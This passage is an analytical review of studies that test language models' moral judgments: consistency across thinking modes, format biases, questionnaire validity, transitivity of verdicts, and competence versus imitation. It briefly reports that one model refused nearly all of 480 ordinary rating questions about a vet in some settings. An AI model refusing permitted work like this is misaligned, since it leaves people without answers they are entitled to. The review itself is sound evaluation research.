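A more basic problem is that Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with thinking off. This guarantees a low starting point, since alpha can't be much above 0.2 if every scenario has at least one dissenter among five models. It also makes some improvement in agreement likely. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs per scenario implies that about 15 of the 21 had a single dissenter. A lone dissenter's answer is more likely than the others' to be unstable, so when that model answers again, in either mode, it will often switch to the majority answer.

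The same process should also break up some unanimous verdicts. On four of the 79 scenarios where the models had all agreed, one model dissented once thinking was on. Over all 100 scenarios, the share of agreeing pairs rose only from about 90% to about 91%. Madur could test whether thinking itself narrows disagreement by picking the disputed scenarios from one set of runs with thinking off, then comparing the two modes on fresh runs.

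Like paraphrasing and answer format, the thinking setting mattered mostly in cases that were already close. The five models changed 25 majority verdicts between them, 21 of them on the disputed scenarios. That is 20% of the verdicts on those scenarios, against 1% on the scenarios where all five models had agreed. Claude and Gemini changed one verdict each, so the other three models made 23 of the 25 changes.

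### Paraphrases, people and tokens

Thinking mode didn't improve any model's consistency on the ten paraphrase pairs, and Claude and DeepSeek were each consistent on one fewer pair with it. Scores without thinking were already so high that there was little room to improve.

The trios look more promising, because three models became more consistent and none became less so. Madur calls thinking mode a defensible default where fairness matters. But the total improvement across all five models is four trios out of 50.

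Some trios also probably shouldn't get a uniform verdict. In one, the person who steals from a supermarket is a parent whose children haven't eaten for two days, a working-class parent whose paycheck is late, or a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. With thinking off, DeepSeek excused the first two and condemned the third. Madur presents this as a typical case of inconsistency, but need is a reason to treat the thefts differently, and a model that gave all three the same verdict would arguably be worse. Without knowing which trios changed, we can't tell whether thinking removed a prejudice or a sensible distinction.

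The models also differed in how much they reasoned. Qwen wrote 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude, which averaged 33, or a sentence or two. Madur describes each setting as the provider's lightest, but GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort although it also offers low, and Gemini's "off" was a minimal level of thinking. Comparisons between the models therefore mix the effect of thinking with the amount of it. The two models that wrote the most also changed the most verdicts, as one would expect if the amount matters. However, GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with 84 tokens, while Gemini changed one with 532.

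### Thinking and format bias

In his study of yes/no answers, Huang measured how much thinking each setting produced and found that models often did not follow the setting. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and GPT-5.6-Luna in 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven, and at maximum effort it used 656.

The next table covers the seven models that Huang tested above low thinking effort, and compares each with thinking off and at the highest setting tried. The first four columns are the components of format bias described earlier. The label and verdict figures come from questions answered with "A" or "B". The last column is the disagreement between differently worded rating questions. Zero is ideal in every column.

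| Model | Word | Position | Label | Verdict attachment | Disagreement between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | −0.40 → −0.05 | +0.04 → −0.09 | 0.14 → 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.15 | −0.05 → −0.04 | +0.03 → −0.06 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.10 → −0.06 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.14 → 0.12 |
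| Claude Opus 5 | −0.22 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | −0.32 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.06 → −0.01 | +0.10 → +0.03 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | −0.08 → −0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | −0.12 → −0.04 | +0.42 → +0.22 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

The most consistent result is in the last column, which Huang does not emphasize. In all seven models, the ratings agreed with each other better at the highest setting. Some of the improvements are small, but all seven would be unlikely to improve by chance. Large biases toward a word, position or label also generally shrank, with exceptions. Sonnet 4.6 lost its bias toward the last position but kept its bias toward "no", and GPT-5.4-mini developed a bias toward "yes". That bias was larger at low effort (+0.18) than at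 high (+0.10), so more thinking doesn't steadily move a bias in one direction.

Luna's results show why a tester should look at the components separately. Its ordinary yes/no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of effort, so a test of that bias alone would suggest that thinking had no effect. But its verdict attachment fell by nearly half, although that measure depends heavily on how the questions are worded.

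A model's ratings can become steadier while its position changes. In both versions of a story about medicine, all three GPT models moved toward the cost-benefit action when they thought more. GPT-5.4-mini changed sides in one version, going from −0.28 to +0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1. The design doesn't show which side is right. Opus 5 moved by only 0.06 on average across the dilemmas.

Changing the thinking setting can affect a model's answers even when the model does almost no thinking. Sonnet 5 wrote reasoning in fewer than 1% of calls at low effort, yet when it answered with plus and minus signs, its preference between the two signs was +0.25 with thinking off and −0.11 at low effort. Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 rating questions about a vet with thinking off or at low effort, but none of them when it had a token budget, although it typically used only seven tokens of that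 budget. A model's behavior can evidently change between settings for reasons other than the reasoning it writes out, so even comparing a model with itself across settings doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

A model's behavior can also change from month to month while its name stays the same. Huang found that Sonnet 4.6 at low effort thought in 59% of runs in June 2026 but in none in August. With thinking off, one measure of its preference for a position roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while its yes/no bias stayed at −0.273. Anthropic, Sonnet's developer, says it doesn't update the weights behind a model's name, though the software that serves the model can change. Huang also collected the maximum-effort answers for Sonnet 4.6 about two weeks after the others, so part of the difference in the table may be due to the date.

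GPT-5.5 at high effort and Opus 5 at maximum effort have the cleanest results, with no component in the table larger than 0.04 for GPT-5.5 or 0.06 for Opus 5. However, Opus 5 had a slight bias toward the negative verdict with plus and minus signs (−0.10, with an interval that excludes zero). Opus 5 is the newest model that any of these researchers tested with thinking on and off. The effects of thinking differ so much between models that they give little basis for predicting how it will change the verdicts of later ones.

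## Checking test scores against other behaviour

A tester has to compare a model's scores with its other behaviour to find out what a test measures. Steady verdicts, like those GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 gave across answer formats, don't show this. A model that answers questions about the nurse's glove rule well should also do well on a different test of such rules, and it should notice the bare hands when asked to summarize a day's ward notes. Its verdicts should also be consistent with each other. If it calls breaking the rule worse than being rude to a patient, and rudeness worse than arriving late, it shouldn't call lateness worse than breaking the rule.

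### Questionnaires and conduct

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. One measures sexism and one racism. The third, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, measures how much somebody values care, fairness, loyalty to a group, authority and purity. Jung and colleagues compared the scores with each other and with the models' behaviour using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated.

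Scores on the different questionnaires were related much as they are for people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models with higher scores for valuing authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Models with higher scores for valuing fairness tended to score lower on open hostility to women (−0.37). But with 17 models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.48 one time in twenty, and none of the three is that large. The models also come from only five families, so they are not 17 independent cases.

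This agreement could also arise because developers trained the model to reject offensive statements. Such a model will disagree with "Women are too easily offended" and with similar statements about Black people, so its sexism and racism scores will both be low, however it behaves outside the tests.

Jung and colleagues compared models' test scores with their behavior in other tasks and concluded that the scores do not reflect how the models behave. To check the sexism scores, they had the models write reference letters for men and women. To check the racism scores, they had the models recommend neighborhoods to white and Black people moving to a city. In both cases, models that gave less prejudiced test answers tended to show more bias in the task, with negative correlations that ranged from weak to strong. For morality, the models gave advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, and the correlations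 between this advice and their questionnaire scores were negative or weakly positive.

Jung and colleagues' measures of behavior have problems too. They scored the letters by counting words from five lists, one of which contains "communal" words that people use more often about women. As printed, that list includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", an ordinary letter about a woman counts as more communal than the same letter about a man. One sentence they quote as an example of biased language contains "warm" once and "her" twice.

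The housing result may partly reflect how much the models know about cities. Within model families, larger models tended to show more racial bias in their recommendations but scored lower on the racism questionnaire. A small model that knows little about Chicago's neighborhoods can't steer people toward them by race. Larger models probably know the cities better and have also learned to give polished answers to questionnaires, which would produce a negative correlation between questionnaire scores and biased recommendations even if neither influenced the other.

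The scoring of the advice is open to dispute. In one dilemma, a gentle family dog has seriously injured a child. A model that advises putting the dog down is scored as valuing care, and one that advises keeping it is not, although care could justify either answer. For purity, the questionnaire covers topics such as chastity, while one of the dilemmas is about whether to confront a friend about her body odour. A weak correlation between two such measures shows that they differ, but not which is wrong. Still, anyone who treats a questionnaire score as a model's moral profile needs evidence that the score predicts something, and this study found none.

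MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an undated overview, reports a similar gap from a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each answered a moral questionnaire consistently, but the values they endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases. The figure for people was 17% to 38%. The models did worse, but even people's stated values leave most of their judgments unexplained, so a perfect match would be the wrong standard. (Jung and colleagues describe the same study as finding reasonable validity but low reliability, which is nearly the opposite. Its title, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, fits MINT Lab's account better.)

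### Verdicts that go in a circle

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' verdicts are transitive, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C also judges A worse than C. In their example, a model has to choose among three military targets. Hitting A makes civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B destroys an ally's tanks, and hitting C destroys a religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If each strike had a score for how wrong it is, A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. The model therefore can't have reached these verdicts by comparing how wrong the strikes are, however sensible its explanation of each one.

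Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence stories that people had already rated for wrongness, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats or a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. Each story violates one of seven values: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers made six sets of seven stories, ranging from more to less serious, and paired every story with every other in its set, for 21 pairs per set. Models answered "1" or "2" to indicate which situation in each pair was morally worse. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the five models produced 60 groups of 21 verdicts.

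Like Shaw and colleagues, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model. Let P(x,y) be the probability that the model calls x worse than y. They checked each group of verdicts against three standards:

- **One ranking:** some ranking exists such that P(x,y) is at least 0.5 whenever x ranks above y.
- **One decisive ranking:** the same, but with at least 0.9.
- **A mixture of rankings:** the model may hold several rankings and draw one at random for each question.

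A mixture still limits the probabilities. The chance that a randomly drawn ranking puts x above y and y above z is at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1, and every such ranking also puts x above z. So for any three stories

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

With seven stories, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a program checked whether any combination of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce the probabilities.

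| Model | Groups of verdicts | One ranking | One decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast together | 36 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| All five | 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 passes are strong evidence that the verdicts have some structure, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. A model that flipped coins would almost never pass, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 verdicts follow a ranking. The standard is also strict, since circular verdicts on just one of the 35 possible trios of stories fail the whole group.

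A model's verdicts can follow a ranking that isn't moral. If the stories in each set always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always answered "Situation 1" would pass all three standards, with the sequence as its ranking. Reversing every pair would reveal this, because the ranking would reverse too. Grok came close to this on the fourth set of stories. Its verdicts followed a ranking in both orders, but 18 of the 21 verdicts changed, so in those 18 pairs Grok chose the same position both times. Across all the models, reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the circles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases, including small changes such as two neighboring stories trading places. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with no change in three of its six sets.

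When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the six sets and both orders, four of the five models passed both the one-ranking and the mixture standards. All four put physical care first and loyalty last. The researchers call this an artifact, because for most of these models the averaged ranking matched none of the individual ones. Averaging can create a mixture, since an average of several rankings is one by definition. But averaging over the two orders also cancels a model's preference for a position. The researchers did both kinds of averaging together, so the result doesn't show whether the models had a steady ranking apart from the effects of position.

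The averaged rankings also aren't arbitrary. People's average ratings of the stories give the order, from worst to mildest, physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. GPT-5.2 and Gemini produced the same order except that liberty and emotional care traded places, so their averaged verdicts tracked how bad people found the stories. But this means the rankings may reflect how severe the particular stories were rather than how the models rank values. The loyalty stories were the mildest in every set, and in one of them a mayor says that a neighboring town is much better. Llama 4's verdicts contained 11 circles among the 35 trios even after averaging, and coin flips would produce about nine.

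A model passes if its verdicts could have come from a ranking, whatever the ranking is based on. A model that ranked the stories by length would pass perfectly, so Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for competence. A failure is more informative because it rules out a single stable ranking, though only under the test's conditions. The method requires reading the probability of the answer's first word, so the researchers turned reasoning off in all five models and left out Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities. Reasoning might make the verdicts more coherent, but nobody has tested that with this method.

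### Performance and competence

The test draws on a distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* article that Joshua May co-wrote. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter quotes May as saying, "You can perform well but not understand." He thinks researchers who credit models with moral expertise have assumed competence on evidence of performance.

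One obstacle, which the article calls the facsimile problem, is that a good imitation of moral reasoning produces the same answers as the real thing. The article proposes testing models with adversarial questions, which they haven't seen before and will get wrong if they guess the expected answer. In one example, artificial insemination makes a man both a child's father and its half-brother, as would happen if, for instance, a woman conceived with sperm from her husband's father. A model might condemn this as incest because it resembles other cases, but one that responded to reasons would notice that most of the usual objections to incest don't apply, though other objections might.

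Moral questions also involve many considerations at once. May's example of lying about a surprise party showed why a test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, and he and his colleagues want testers to build both into every question as replaceable details. Such tests could confirm competence as well as reveal its absence, but they would take a lot of work. Five details with two possible values each give 32 versions of a single story, and the tester needs to know which way each change should move the verdict. People may disagree about exactly that when two relevant details interact.

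The last obstacle is moral pluralism, the variation in norms between cultures and areas of life. May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can remove it, and they suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Wasson and colleagues propose their mixture standard to measure whether a model holds several moral outlooks at once, and the models met it in 13 of 60 cases. But meeting it shows only that several rankings can account for a model's verdicts, not that the model uses the right one for each community.

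May thinks current systems probably lack moral competence, but he says the tests that could settle the question don't exist yet.

### Judging the reasons

Researchers can look beyond a model's answers by examining the reasons it gives. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer, but only 33 asked models for reasons and 27 judged the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the verdicts were actually based on the stated reasons.

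Their objection to reference answers is philosophical. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so the tester has to combine their verdicts, and the combined verdicts may be incoherent. For example, suppose one person ranks three acts A, B, C from worst to least bad, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the tester uses majority voting, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, each by two votes to one. A model that matched this answer key perfectly would fail the one-ranking standard, although each person's ranking is coherent.

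Snoswell and colleagues want testers to judge models by what we expect of a reasonable person, rather than by whether they give a correct answer. A reasonable person's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, she can give adequate reasons for them, she treats similar cases alike, and her mistakes are understandable. This describes a good adviser better than agreement with survey responses does, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and reasonable people will disagree about that too. The review by Snoswell and colleagues counts ten papers that check whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range, but later describes this criterion as untouched, so it is unclear how much work exists on it.

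*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) scores a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. According to MINT Lab, it applies 23,018 criteria written by experts to 1,000 scenarios, and models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. These scores measure the quality of the written argument, but not whether that argument produced the verdict.

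There is some evidence that the reasons a model gives often don't match the considerations behind its verdict. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study of more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained a verdict afterwards. If the same considerations were behind both, it shouldn't matter much whether the reasons came before or after the verdict.

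A tester could change the fact a model cites to check directly whether that fact explains the model's verdict. Suppose a model condemns a nurse for not wearing gloves because the patient was bleeding. If it finds another reason to condemn her when there is no blood and nothing else requires gloves, the bleeding probably wasn't why it condemned her the first time. Snoswell and colleagues argue more generally that a justification has value only if the model would treat it as equally binding in similar cases.

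### People are inconsistent too

Human judgments also change with order and wording, according to several studies that Wasson and colleagues cite. Jung and colleagues gave 144 Americans both the original questionnaires and reworded versions, and found that most models were about as consistent as the people. On the moral questionnaire, even Gemma 3 12B, which gave the same answer to only 41% of the reworded items, fell within the human range.

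That range is very wide, however, because Jung and colleagues counted a model as unreliable only if its consistency would make it an outlier among the human participants. When the answer scale was reversed, a change they expected to have little or no effect on people, the 17 models kept an average of only 58% of their answers on the moral questionnaire (calculated from the paper's figures). Cheung and colleagues compared people and models directly and found larger shifts in the models. Wasson and colleagues still regard the general comparison between people and models as unsettled.

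No human judge is perfectly consistent, so we can't reasonably demand perfect consistency from a model. But that doesn't show that an inconsistent model is good enough. We put up with an inconsistent friend partly because we know her and can ask somebody else, whereas one model may advise millions of people, and its bias toward the option listed first affects all of them in the same way.

### Is reliable performance enough?

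Another reply is that users need good answers and have no reason to care how a model reaches them. May notes that many people prefer a model's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and suggests putting moral problems to the best models with reasoning turned on to see this. The suggestion is fair, since Wasson and colleagues' results come from models with reasoning off. But a good imitation of moral reasoning would also produce impressive conversation, and in *Discerning What Matters* several models did worse than members of the public at picking out what mattered in new stories. Those models are now more than a year old, so the comparison needs repeating.

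For some uses, good test performance is enough. If a hospital wants a model only to check whether staff followed a written glove rule, it can test the model on a large sample of its own records and measure the errors. A theory of moral competence would add little. Snoswell and colleagues similarly concede that an AI agent acting on its own could manage without ethical reasoning if its developers confined it so tightly that they could foresee every ethical question and settle it in advance.

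Outside such limits, a record of good answers supports predictions only about similar cases. For example, a model with a low sexism score on the questionnaires could still write stereotyped letters. May and his co-authors argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, because a model that responds to the relevant considerations should also respond to them in cases nobody tested. The argument is sound, but it applies only if the model does respond to those considerations. It gives testers a reason to look for competence, but they still have to test performance in the setting where people will use the model.

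### Ruling out imitation

No finite set of tests can logically rule out imitation, because a long enough list of memorized responses could have produced any answers a model gave. The same is true of people, whose competence we accept on finite evidence.

Some tests are harder to pass by imitation than others. Suppose a competent model would pass a familiar test 98% of the time and an imitator 95%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is competent by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so it is nearly worthless as evidence. If a competent model would pass a new adversarial test 90% of the time and an imitator 20%, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5. Passing three such tests would multiply them by about 91 if the tests were independent. Independence is difficult to achieve because tests written by the same people, with the same kind of story and the same answer format, tend to share flaws, so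 an imitator that passes one is likely to pass the others.

An imitator that passed every new test, and changed its verdict exactly when a relevant fact changed, would also be hard to distinguish from a competent model as May and his co-authors define one. The skeptic could still deny that it understands anything, but the disagreement would no longer be about whether its answers depend on the right considerations.
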